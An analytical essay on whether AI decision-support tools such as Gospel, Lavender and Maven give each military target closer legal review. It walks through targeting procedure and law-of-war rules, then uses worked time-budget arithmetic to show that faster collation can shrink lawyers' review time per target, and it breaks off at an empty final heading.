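# Whether AI decision support increases legal scrutiny of each military target

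## Legal review of a strike and the AI tools that feed it

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that gathers, sorts or interprets data and makes suggestions to the people who decide on military strikes. Armed forces have used computers in targeting for decades, but the older programs followed fixed rules, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) traces the move to newer systems that learn patterns from large stores of imagery, communications and other records. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

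Some officers and scholars of the law of war argue that AI decision-support software does hours of searching, which leaves analysts and lawyers more time to examine each proposed strike. Critics answer that armed forces use the time to carry out more strikes. The disagreement is about scrutiny per target, meaning the time, independent evidence and real power to reject that human reviewers bring to one proposed strike. Settling it requires knowing what the review consists of and at which points the software is used.

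### From first lead to approval

The United States publishes its targeting procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Suppose an adversary may be storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. Before anyone looks at the building, the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, issues guidance on objectives, priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and any delegated approval powers.

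Intelligence staff then find and assemble the intelligence about a possible target before anyone judges it, a step called collation. For the warehouse, this might be satellite pictures, intercepted calls, an informant's report and old database entries. Once the analysts think the building could be a target, they nominate it for development and open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material. When the folder meets a set standard of detail, the warehouse moves to a list of candidates.

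Some candidate targets go on to intelligence vetting, in which national agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency check whether analysts have correctly described what the place is and does. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for high-risk cases, so they keep it for targets that analysts could easily misidentify or that may also have a civilian use. A commander may still strike a target after the agencies have raised doubts about it.

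Validation is the stage with legal force. A validation board or similar body checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set when forces may open fire). If it passes, staff add it to a list of validated targets, with or without restrictions on how forces may attack it. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools and other protected sites. The air, land and naval commands then nominate targets from the validated lists for strikes in a given period.

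Planners next match a weapon to the building, and trained and certified staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. Under the doctrine, the decision to strike does not rest on a casualty figure alone. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre, the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision.

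The Joint Chiefs of Staff task the legal adviser, a staff judge advocate in US forces, with advising on the law throughout this sequence and reviewing both the choice of targets and the assignment of forces to them. They set no minimum time or depth for this duty. Defense One (2026) gives a simpler account of the staff work, placing the lawyer between the weapons planner and the officers who turn the target database into a war plan.

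The joint force commander then normally receives a summary briefing and a draft list of targets in order of priority, and approves, rejects or amends the list. The warehouse may be one line on that list. After approval, the unit that will carry out the strike plans the mission in detail and confirms that the target is still what and where the analysts thought it was.

Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), describe a similar chain in a public statement last updated in October 2026. An intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike after hearing from other professionals. The procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and forbid approval by category. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at the US Military Academy, writes in the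 Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that between the intelligence officer's approval and the strike, operators, planners, analysts and legal advisers in a planning cell or similar body work out whether and how to attack.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which forces use for strikes they plan in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, and it fits the same checks into a shorter sequence of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation, the legal check and the collateral damage estimate all fall within the "target" step, and staff may work on several steps at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to both kinds of targeting but accept that analysts may describe a dynamic target in less detail. When one aircraft carries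 both the sensors and the weapons, it can complete every step up to the attack with a much shorter approval process.

How much is lost depends on what the target folder already contained. A known missile launcher that reappears may have passed validation weeks before, while an unexpected truck has no folder. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war), points out that a satellite picture of a new target may be hard to get immediately, and that commanders often want an answer before analysts have combined the sources and stated their confidence.

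### The three legal questions

The reviewer has to answer three questions about the warehouse, and the treaty text for each is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. A warehouse full of rockets meets both conditions but may meet neither once the rockets have been moved, so the age of the intelligence matters legally as well as practically. A different test applies to people. Attackers may target combatants, members of organised armed groups and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities.

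Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

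The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Applying it means comparing two forecasts, and neither article sets a ratio for weighing them.

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the Protocol, but both accept much of this as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Schmitt writes in a Lieber Institute essay that both regard Article 52(2) as an accurate statement of custom. Both countries' militaries also include proportionality and precautions in their own rules. States that accept the same text can still interpret it differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, count an object's contribution to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as a contribution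 to military action, though that term is not in the treaty definition.

None of the articles specifies how long a review must last. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, quotes the nearest thing to a standard of diligence, which is in the 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under the commentary, commanders cannot know every target personally, so they must call for more information if there is even slight doubt, and their evaluation must include "a serious check of its accuracy". Voss turns this into a list of what a decision-maker should be able to learn from the analysts: what the target gives the enemy, where it is and when someone last located it, how the analysts identified it, what a strike would do to civilians, and how certain the analysts are and why. The last item is easy to misread because "likely" can mean a probability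 of 55 per cent under US intelligence standards.

### Gospel, Lavender and Maven

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other objects. According to the IDF, which first used it in operations in 2021, it combines separate datasets and suggests objects that may have a link to an armed group. An analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion independently, and may not rely on the suggestion alone to identify a target. Lavender deals with people, and the IDF describes it as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF denies that it is a list of people whom forces may attack. On this account, both tools are used at the collation stage, before the first human approval. Schmitt's Lieber Institute essay adds that neither tool estimates collateral damage. They are relevant to whether something is a military objective and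 to the duty to verify that, but the planning cell assesses proportionality.

The allegations come mainly from two outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reports the same essay summarises. In November 2023 they reported that Gospel produced automatic recommendations for attacking the private homes of suspected militants. In April 2024 +972 reported its sources' claims that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, in some cases after about 20 seconds, without checking why the machine had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, conclude from the reported uses that the tools are now used to identify, select and nominate targets, and that they could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in those steps.

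The IDF statement and the allegations can largely both be true, because the statement is mostly about what the procedures require and the allegations are about what officers did under them. They conflict on some points, above all on whether Lavender's output ever served as a list of targets, and outsiders cannot settle that from the published record. Schmitt, who defends the tools in principle, says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli forces use them.

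Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes the Maven Smart System as a command-and-control platform, built by Palantir, that fuses data from upwards of 150 sources. US forces used it from the first day of the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that it helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons. Maven therefore plays a part in collating data, ranking targets and matching weapons to them. The choice of weapon is one of the precautions in Article 57, so Maven is involved in more of the legal review than the IDF say Gospel or Lavender is.

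Maven is also becoming a routine office tool. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The following month, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that every Marine Corps command could now use it.

US commanders insist on the human role as firmly as the Israelis do. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war, said publicly in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In the same statement, carried by DefenseScoop, he said that AI tools could reduce processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. He named neither the tools nor the processes. If he meant the steps between a target's nomination and its approval, the time saved would come out of the legal review,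 but if he meant the search through archives, the review would be unaffected.

### What would count as scrutiny

Defense One notes that US policy requires humans to select all targets, but that requirement doesn't establish how much legal scrutiny each target receives. An officer could satisfy it by spending an afternoon on the target folder for a warehouse, or by opening a list and clicking to approve. A signature identifies the person who approved a strike, but it isn't evidence of what that person read, whether anyone could have changed the outcome, or how many other names were on the page.

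Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice when one's own check would show it to be wrong, can turn the human into a passive approver. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried that AI targeting may outpace human checks, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, which needs to be shown.

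An armed force could show it with records of four things.

| Measure | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Person-minutes | Time that all reviewers together spend judging one proposal, leaving out collation | A long look at a thin folder adds no evidence |
| Independent sources | Separate origins of the intelligence | Two reports of one intercepted call look like two sources |
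| Access to raw intelligence | Whether reviewers can open the original image or recording, and how often they do | Permission to look is worth little if nobody looks |
| Rejection rate | Share of proposals that reviewers refuse or send back | A low rate fits both good proposals and careless review |

If two analysts spend 25 minutes each on the warehouse and a lawyer spends ten, the review takes 60 person-minutes. The average for a campaign is the total reviewing time divided by the number of targets proposed, not the number approved, since rejected proposals take time to review too.

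Sources are harder to count, and the software adds to the difficulty. The IDF say that their tools work on intelligence that analysts have already gathered and generate nothing new. If so, a suggestion from Gospel only rearranges existing sources, and a reviewer who treats it as another source counts the same intelligence twice. More review time does not make up for missing evidence either. Voss observes that US commanders rarely include civilian objects in their priority questions for intelligence collection, which leaves reviewers with less of the information they need to judge proportionality.

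Schmitt writes in a Lieber Institute essay that Israeli analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a Gospel suggestion. The complaint in the +972 reports was that nobody had to do so for Lavender. A log of opened files would help show whether analysts consulted the intelligence, which a rule allowing access cannot show.

The rejection rate comes closest to measuring the power to stop a strike, provided that it counts only refusals by a validation board or a commander, because vetting agencies and legal advisers only advise. Even then, an army that approves 98 per cent of proposals may have excellent analysts or inattentive reviewers. To find out which, someone would have to add proposals known to be wrong to the queue and count how many were rejected.

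## The argument that AI frees time for closer review

Michael Schmitt wrote for the Lieber Institute in June 2024 that Gospel and Lavender "free up time to assess the object or person more thoroughly". The IDF make a similar argument in the questions and answers attached to their own statement, where they write that technology can help analysts organise and cross-reference information, and so allow personnel "to focus on assessment, verification, and decision-making". Neither text gives a figure for the time saved or the time anyone then spends on a target.

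The conclusion that each target gets a closer review follows only if four premises hold:

1. The tools cut the time that collation takes.
2. The saving reaches the people who review targets.
3. Those people spend it on the targets they already have, and not on additional ones.
4. More time and fuller information make the review better.

Proponents have written a good deal about collation time and the quality of the resulting analysis, but much less about who gets the saved time and how they use it, which are matters for commanders and governments to decide.

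### How much collation time the tools save

These tools are meant to address a complaint older than Gospel or Lavender, that militaries collect more intelligence than they can process. Defense News (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said in 2017 that the shortage was more in processing and distributing intelligence than in the platforms that collected it. Task & Purpose quotes Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, as saying that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

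Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to deal with this backlog. His founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team a narrow first task in the campaign against Islamic State. The team had to supply software that detects and classifies objects in drone video and alerts the analysts watching it. Work expected this to "reduce the human factors burden" of video analysis, increase actionable intelligence and improve military decisions. Relief for analysts was thus an official aim, alongside speed and a larger output of intelligence. Work did not write what analysts should do with the time saved. The memorandum contains nothing about the legal review of targets, and the Pentagon's general counsel appears in it only as one of several offices overseeing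 the project.

Schmitt argues that the IDF has so many sensors that it collects more intelligence than people can sort, and that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can contribute significantly to targeting errors. In his example, the IDF intercepts a call made from a suspected Hamas operative's phone about a future rocket attack. An analyst who has to decide whether the caller is a lawful target can query Lavender and receive every data point already collected on that person.

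The largest figures for the time saved come from Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who has taken part in deliberations on proposed targets. He told the interviewer for AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow* that Gospel provides around 200 targets in a week to ten days, and that 20 to 30 intelligence officers would need around 300 days to produce as many. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), however, Mimran and three co-authors wrote that the system does in seconds what used to take numerous analysts several weeks. They placed the 200 targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, whereas Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, placed them in the Israeli operation of 2021. The seconds may refer to the computation and the ten days to the delivery of finished suggestions, but Mimran does not explain the difference. The saving is large in every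 version, but none separates the hours officers spent searching from the hours they spent judging what they had found, which is the breakdown most needed to assess the argument.

Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command made a similar claim about the war with Iran. Besides his remark about turning hours or days into seconds, he said that AI systems help his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). This part of his statement, at least, is plainly about collating data. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he repeated the claim at a Pentagon briefing in April and again gave faster decisions as the benefit.

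The tools almost certainly save collation time on targets that need a long search, but other targets need hardly any searching. Schmitt points out that troops under fire from a building don't need Gospel to identify it as a military objective, and that using the system may not be feasible against a target that will soon be gone. In those cases reviewers are already short of time, and the software can save them little searching.

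### Who receives the saving

Schmitt's sentence is about the time software saves intelligence analysts. The legal adviser and the rest of the planning cell work later in the process and never did most of the searching, so they gain time only if the target folder reaches them sooner and their deadline stays the same. If the deadline becomes earlier by the same amount, the lawyer has as much time as before. If more folders arrive, the lawyer has less time for each.

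Even the analyst may not have the saved hour for closer review. Schmitt writes in the same Lieber Institute essay that Lavender makes the analyst's job easier, "thereby accelerating the process". Any part of the hour that the analyst uses to finish earlier is not available for looking harder. Schmitt claims both benefits without saying how he expects the time to be divided.

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discuss staffing in more detail than Schmitt does. They studied the 72-hour cycle in which US staffs plan a day's air missions. Assigning aircraft to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours of that cycle, and they estimate that software could reduce this to a few hours, including time for people to check and revise the result. Staff freed from the mechanics "could focus on oversight and review, and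 overall manpower would be reduced". They do not estimate how much of the saving would go to closer oversight and how much to reducing staff.

The review they have in mind there is also a review of a flying schedule. They predict savings in manpower and time for the earlier stage, when staff develop and nominate targets, but do not mention review, even though this stage is much closer to the legal questions. But they do list the risk that commanders, impressed by capable software, will underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs.

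### More time per target, or more targets

The argument assumes that reviewers will spend the time AI frees on the targets they already have, but no proponent defends this assumption. Schmitt writes about "the object or person," starting from a single target and considering what the analyst can now do with it. The IDF does the same in its answer about "assessment, verification, and decision-making." Neither text sets a limit on how many objects or persons the analyst has to assess.

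Mimran comes closest to making this argument, though his reasoning supports producing more targets. He told AFCEA that in earlier conflicts with Hamas, Israeli forces used up their best targets, which they had prepared over a long time, in the first three or four weeks. Human teams could not prepare new ones fast enough, so the forces settled for weaker intelligence, which he said led to violations of the law of war. With Gospel, he said, "the first and the 200th targets are essentially of the same level of quality".

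Mimran's argument is worth taking seriously because independent evidence is part of scrutiny. Without the software, a building considered for attack in the sixth week might have had much less evidence in its file. But Mimran assumes the campaign will keep needing targets, and he values the software for helping to supply them. He also offers no measure of quality, so equal quality could mean equally good or equally poor.

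His figures can be used to estimate how review time could change. Twenty officers working for 300 days on 200 targets spend 30 officer-days on each one, including the search for material. Suppose the same twenty now only review Gospel's suggestions, and keep up with 200 every ten days. Each target then gets one officer-day. If the officers used to spend more than one of the thirty days judging a target, each target now gets less judgement than before. An army could avoid this by adding reviewers or letting suggestions wait, but not if it kept the same staff and acted on everything the system produced.

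Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher and critic of Israel's use of the tools, accepts in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that their output might be a useful starting point, much like a specialised search engine, if the IDF employed enough analysts to follow up every suggestion. He objects that "data aggregation is not 'analysis'", and that someone still has to do the analysis afterwards.

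Mimran and Dahan concede that when a system generates targets rapidly and the commander has limited time to review them, the result may fall short of the duty to take feasible precautions. They respond, as the IDF do, that the tools serve only the early phase and that others examine the target afterwards. This answers the charge that nobody else checks the target, but it does not solve the shortage of time, because a faster first stage sends more work to the second unless someone limits the flow or expands the second stage. Mimran and Dahan also ask that, in every case, another authority separately approve the target and legal advisers and other experts examine it, but they do not say how many advisers this would take.

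### Whether fuller information improves the review

Schmitt is most persuasive on the quality of the information. In the case of the suspected rocket warehouse, the tool may bring up an informant's report that three families have moved in, which an analyst searching by hand would have missed. It may update the record faster than a person could and show that trucks took the rockets away last week. It may also remove two hundred irrelevant mentions of the same street, so the analyst reads the ten that matter. Schmitt adds that finer detail helps with later precautions. Planners who know which part of a building the enemy uses may be able to choose a weapon and an angle of attack that spare the rest.

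The IDF also describe the resulting analysis as more informed, more precise and less prone to error, though they publish no error rates with or without the tools. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes a developer of targeting software who makes the same modest claim, that trained officers can make decisions "with better data".

Schmitt says the benefit depends on forces using the tools under reasonable procedures, and on the accuracy and reliability of the process that generates the output. He accepts that such tools narrow what the analyst sees, but replies that they do so by weeding out what is apparently irrelevant. Yet a message that has no bearing on whether the warehouse holds rockets may be highly relevant to who sleeps there, and an analyst who sees only the filtered material has no easy way to notice what is missing. Steven Rogers,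 a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, similarly warned AFCEA that people who trust the AI too much at the front end might miss anomalies they would normally have found.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also note that officers learn to double-check what they receive. Software should make this easier, but officers who believe that the system "already cross-checks everything" may do less of it. Human Rights Watch (2026) goes further and argues that decision support can degrade the human judgement on which compliance with the law depends, because statistical inference replaces the qualitative judgements that the law demands. If that is right, extra review time would not help much, since reviewers would spend it looking at a probability. Neither text establishes how often any of this happens.

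There is also a case for better information that does not depend on saved time. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) starts from about 2,000 incidents in which military operations had harmed civilians. The incidents showed that US forces in Afghanistan had mistaken civilians for the target about half the time, whereas the forces had assumed that they were hitting valid targets and harming people nearby. Precision-guided weapons do not correct this error, because they hit whomever the forces have identified as the target.

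Lewis and Ilachinski therefore proposed software that looks for specific mistakes. One program would watch the area around a target and send an alert if more people entered it. Another would compare recent imagery with the pictures used for the collateral damage estimate and flag changes, such as extra vehicles beside a house. Others would detect when operators were no longer tracking the original vehicle, or recognise a red cross or red crescent that the crew had overlooked.

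Lewis and Ilachinski also recommended what soldiers call tactical patience, taking time to verify a target when the situation allows. In one of their examples, an attack helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another vantage point, saw that the two were children and held their fire. Lewis and Ilachinski thought software might be able to prompt such a pause when certain risk factors were present.

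Unlike Gospel, these programs work on a target that forces have already chosen. Each alert gives people something more to check, so the programs would add to the work of review instead of freeing time for it. Lewis and Ilachinski thus support the premise that better information improves review, and their case does not depend on the other three premises. They doubted that armed forces wanted such tools, because they saw no military seeking equipment for its value in reducing civilian harm, and they called what remained "a matter of will".

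If the information is as useful as Schmitt thinks, leaving it unused becomes a legal problem. He writes in his Lieber Institute essay that it is "at least arguable" that failing to use Gospel or Lavender would violate the obligation to take feasible precautions in certain circumstances. His reasoning presumably rests on the duty to verify in Article 57. If a query that takes seconds would have turned up the report about the three families, planners who did not run it skipped a feasible check. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites a similar argument from 2019 that the duty of "constant care" to spare civilians includes efforts to use new technology, including AI, to give planners more information and make their deliberation more effective.

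Schmitt hedges the point heavily, and he is right to, because the case for a duty depends on how good the tool is. The duty is also narrow, since a planner could satisfy it by running the query and reading the result, without spending more time on the target than before. Whether the law also requires anyone to spend the saved time on verification is a separate question.

### Faster, better informed, more closely reviewed

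The table shows which of the four premises each proponent asserts.

| Proponent | Collation takes less time | Reviewers get the saving | They spend it on existing targets | Review improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt, Lieber Institute | Asserted | Asserted for analysts | Implied | Asserted, if the output is reliable |
| IDF | Asserted | Asserted for "human personnel" | Unstated | Asserted |
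| Mimran, AFCEA | Asserted, with figures | Unstated | Unstated; he stresses new targets | Asserted for the quality of intelligence |
| Cooper, DefenseScoop | Asserted | Unstated | Unstated | Asserted for decisions |
| Work, Department of Defense | An aim | An aim, for video analysts | Unstated | An aim, for decisions |
| Lewis and Ilachinski | Not part of their case | Not part of their case | Not part of their case | Asserted for checks on a chosen target |

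The gaps are easy to overlook because proponents often treat three claims as one. A decision is faster if less time passes between the first lead on the warehouse and the commander's answer. It is better informed if the reviewers have more relevant or more recent intelligence. The warehouse gets more review only if people spend more time judging it, consult more independent evidence or have more power to refuse it. Cooper's description of the benefit, "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", covers speed and information but not review. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) dispute the usual case for AI, and their summary of that case also leaves out review. In their summary, proponents promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the law, based on faster data processing, pattern recognition and prediction.

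AI can make decisions about targets faster and better informed while reducing the time spent reviewing each one. Suppose that collating the folder on the warehouse used to take five hours and reviewing it took one. Software cuts the collation to ten minutes and also finds the report about the families. The commander now wants twice as many targets from the same reviewers, who spend 30 minutes on each. The answer on the warehouse takes 40 minutes instead of six hours and is based on better information, but the reviewers have spent half as long on it.

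The shorter review might still lead to the better decision, since one report about three families can be more useful than half an hour of reading. A defender of the tools could reasonably argue this, but the argument would then depend on better information instead of Schmitt's statement about freed time, and it would need evidence that the information is better.

Governments have heard the speed of AI used to support different conclusions about time for review. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) compiles states' submissions to the Secretary-General and covers both opportunities and challenges. When delegates and civil society groups met in Geneva in June 2026, many observed that AI speeds up combat decisions and so leaves less time for informed human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Cooper praises the same acceleration but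 concludes that it frees time. Whether either conclusion holds depends on how commanders use the added speed.

Greater accuracy would not by itself show that AI frees time for closer review. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) accepts that AI may improve the ability to tell lawful from unlawful targets, but worries that this could increase the scale of lawful destruction. The law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armed forces have often held back because they could not find or strike them all. He imagines a human-led process that identifies one hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. If each target took an hour to review, the workload would rise from a hundred hours a year to fifty hours a day, even if every AI suggestion were correct.

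## Where the saved time can go

An armed force that collates intelligence faster can use the saved hours to review each target more closely, to handle more targets, or to make do with fewer staff. A simple time budget shows how these uses compete. For a team of analysts who do both the collating and the reviewing:

review time per target = (staff hours − targets × collation time) ÷ targets

Collation time here means hours per target, and "targets" again includes rejected proposals.

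In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 staff hours a day. Each target takes four hours to collate and one hour to review, so the team handles 20 targets a day. A tool then cuts collation to half an hour per target.

At 20 targets a day, the day's collation now takes ten hours instead of 80, and spending the 70 hours saved on review raises it from one hour per target to four and a half. Review time falls back to one hour per target at about 67 targets a day and to 20 minutes at 120. At 200, collation takes all the available time, leaving none for review.

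With an hour's review, a target used to take five staff hours and now takes one and a half, so the team can more than triple its targets before the review has to be shorter than it was. Schmitt's claim that the tools free time for closer assessment can still hold if the number of targets grows, as long as it grows by less than that.

The commander could also cut the staff. Thirty staff hours a day would be enough to give each of 20 targets the same one-hour review as before, so the review would be no closer even though the tool had worked as promised. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect staff cuts to take up part of the time saved in the planning work they studied.

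The result is an average, and a team could average one hour per target by spending four hours on every fourth target and approving the rest without review.

### The lawyers' ten hours

Faster collation does not shorten the legal advisers' own work. According to an account of Israeli procedure in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, they are supposed to verify, in a short time, both the factual claims about a target and whether attacking it would be legal.

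Suppose the invented force has a separate pool of lawyers with ten hours a day for reviewing targets.

| Targets a day | Collation per target | Analysts' review per target | Lawyers' review per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before the tool | 4 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 20, with the tool | 30 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 55 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 67 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 9 minutes |
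| 120 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |

As the number of targets rises from 20 to 120 a day, the lawyers' time per target falls from 30 minutes to five, however much time the analysts save. At 55 targets a day, the two groups together spend 90 minutes on each target, the same as before the tool arrived. An army that published only this total could truthfully say that review had not declined, although the lawyers had lost almost two-thirds of their time per target. Keeping the original standard at 120 targets a day would take less than twice as many analyst hours (180) but six times as many lawyer hours (60).

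If the lawyers must spend at least half an hour on each target, they can clear at most 20 targets a day. Faster analysts would only lengthen the queue, so a sensible commander would tell them to examine their 20 targets more thoroughly. This bottleneck would protect the review. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set no minimum, and without one the lawyers can keep up with any number of targets by spending less time on each, which causes no delay that would make anyone notice a bottleneck.

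The timing of the work matters too. If the analysts deliver all 20 folders in the last hour of a single lawyer's ten-hour shift, and the commander won't wait, the lawyer has three minutes for each target, however well organised the folders are. Good organisation may still help the lawyer use that time better.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

The best theoretical reason to expect closer review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. It defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as deciding what outcomes are worth. For the suspected rocket warehouse, prediction is estimating the chance that it holds rockets, and judgment is deciding how much danger to the families nearby that chance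 would justify.

When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of what they use with it, as with bread and butter. Similarly, machine learning makes prediction easier, but someone must still decide what the possible outcomes of each prediction are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore conclude that military AI will make human judgment more important. They also argue from history that machines replacing people in one part of the decision cycle have tended to strain other parts, which often then needed more human labour. They class intelligence and planning as work for people and machines together, because the data are plentiful but the judgments are difficult, and they expect people to work hard at guiding and auditing the software.

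This is a good argument for hiring reviewers, but it does not establish that each target will get more review. If an army employed twice as many reviewers on six times as many targets, its demand for judgment would double, but each target would get a third of the attention it used to get. A lawyer's time can also become more valuable simply because there is too little of it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay make an exception for judgments that people can specify in advance. If a commander can define precisely when to act, one decision can cover many cases. A fixed limit on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets would be one such decision. Reviewers would then only have to compare an estimate with the limit, which takes seconds, and easier prediction would reduce the judgment that goes into each strike.

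Two papers by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb limit the argument further. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) shows that better prediction makes some types of judgment more valuable and others less so, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved the result. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019) finds that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment in war notoriously difficult, so this condition may well fail in targeting.

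In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), Goldfarb and Lindsay add that war may not supply the good data and clear judgment that make AI prediction useful. They call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate" in a passage reproduced on the website OODA Loop. The effect on review time seems indeterminate too. The economics explains why an army that adopts these tools ought to want more reviewers, but the army may or may not pay for them.

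### When something else limits the strikes

The case for closer review is stronger where the number of targets can't rise. If the invented force is limited to 20 targets a day, it can use the 70 saved hours only to lengthen reviews or reduce staff.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, described two such limits to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At the start of that war, his planners could not drop a bomb anywhere in the country without approval from the four-star general in charge of US Central Command. In 2015, planners of the campaign against Islamic State in Syria told him that approving a target could take over 45 days, because the rules for some targets demanded complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage. Policy limited the pace of strikes in both cases, so faster collation could have done little to increase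 them, though it might have helped analysts reach the certainty that the rules required.

But commanders may relax a limit of this kind once they have the tool. Deptula cited these cases as examples of excessive caution, and he believes the Afghan rules made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. The magazine's article suggests that software which gives commanders more assurance about civilians could, in theory, overcome such delays. A commander who relaxes the rules because the tool seems reliable removes the limit that would have caused the saved time to be spent on review. Deptula also expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, and says he would not use such tools against an invasion fleet.

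The supply of aircraft and munitions limits strikes more firmly than policy does. If the invented force can carry out only 30 strikes a day and proposes only 30 targets, its analysts have two hours and 50 minutes for each target and its lawyers have 20 minutes. But staff can propose more targets than the aircraft can hit. With 100 proposals for those 30 strikes, the analysts have half an hour for each. The lawyers have six minutes for each if they review every proposal, and 20 only if planners choose the 30 targets first.

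Munitions are also becoming less of a constraint. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) reports that a single Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while total US production of 155 mm artillery shells is 50,000.

Israel's air force had the opposite problem, the shortage of targets that Mimran described. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes that Israel announced a targeting directorate of several hundred people in 2019 to build up a stock of targets in advance. Where aircraft are waiting for targets, faster collation can lead directly to more strikes.

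Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, warns against assuming that armies will use whatever destructive power they have. Watson argues that even hypersonic missiles and stealth aircraft depend on deliberate targeting cycles, command authority and legal review. This is a fair objection to predicting the number of strikes from technical specifications alone. It is less useful for judging whether lawyers will have enough time for review, because they can restrain a commander only if they have time to find a reason to object.

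### Restraint that came from lack of capacity

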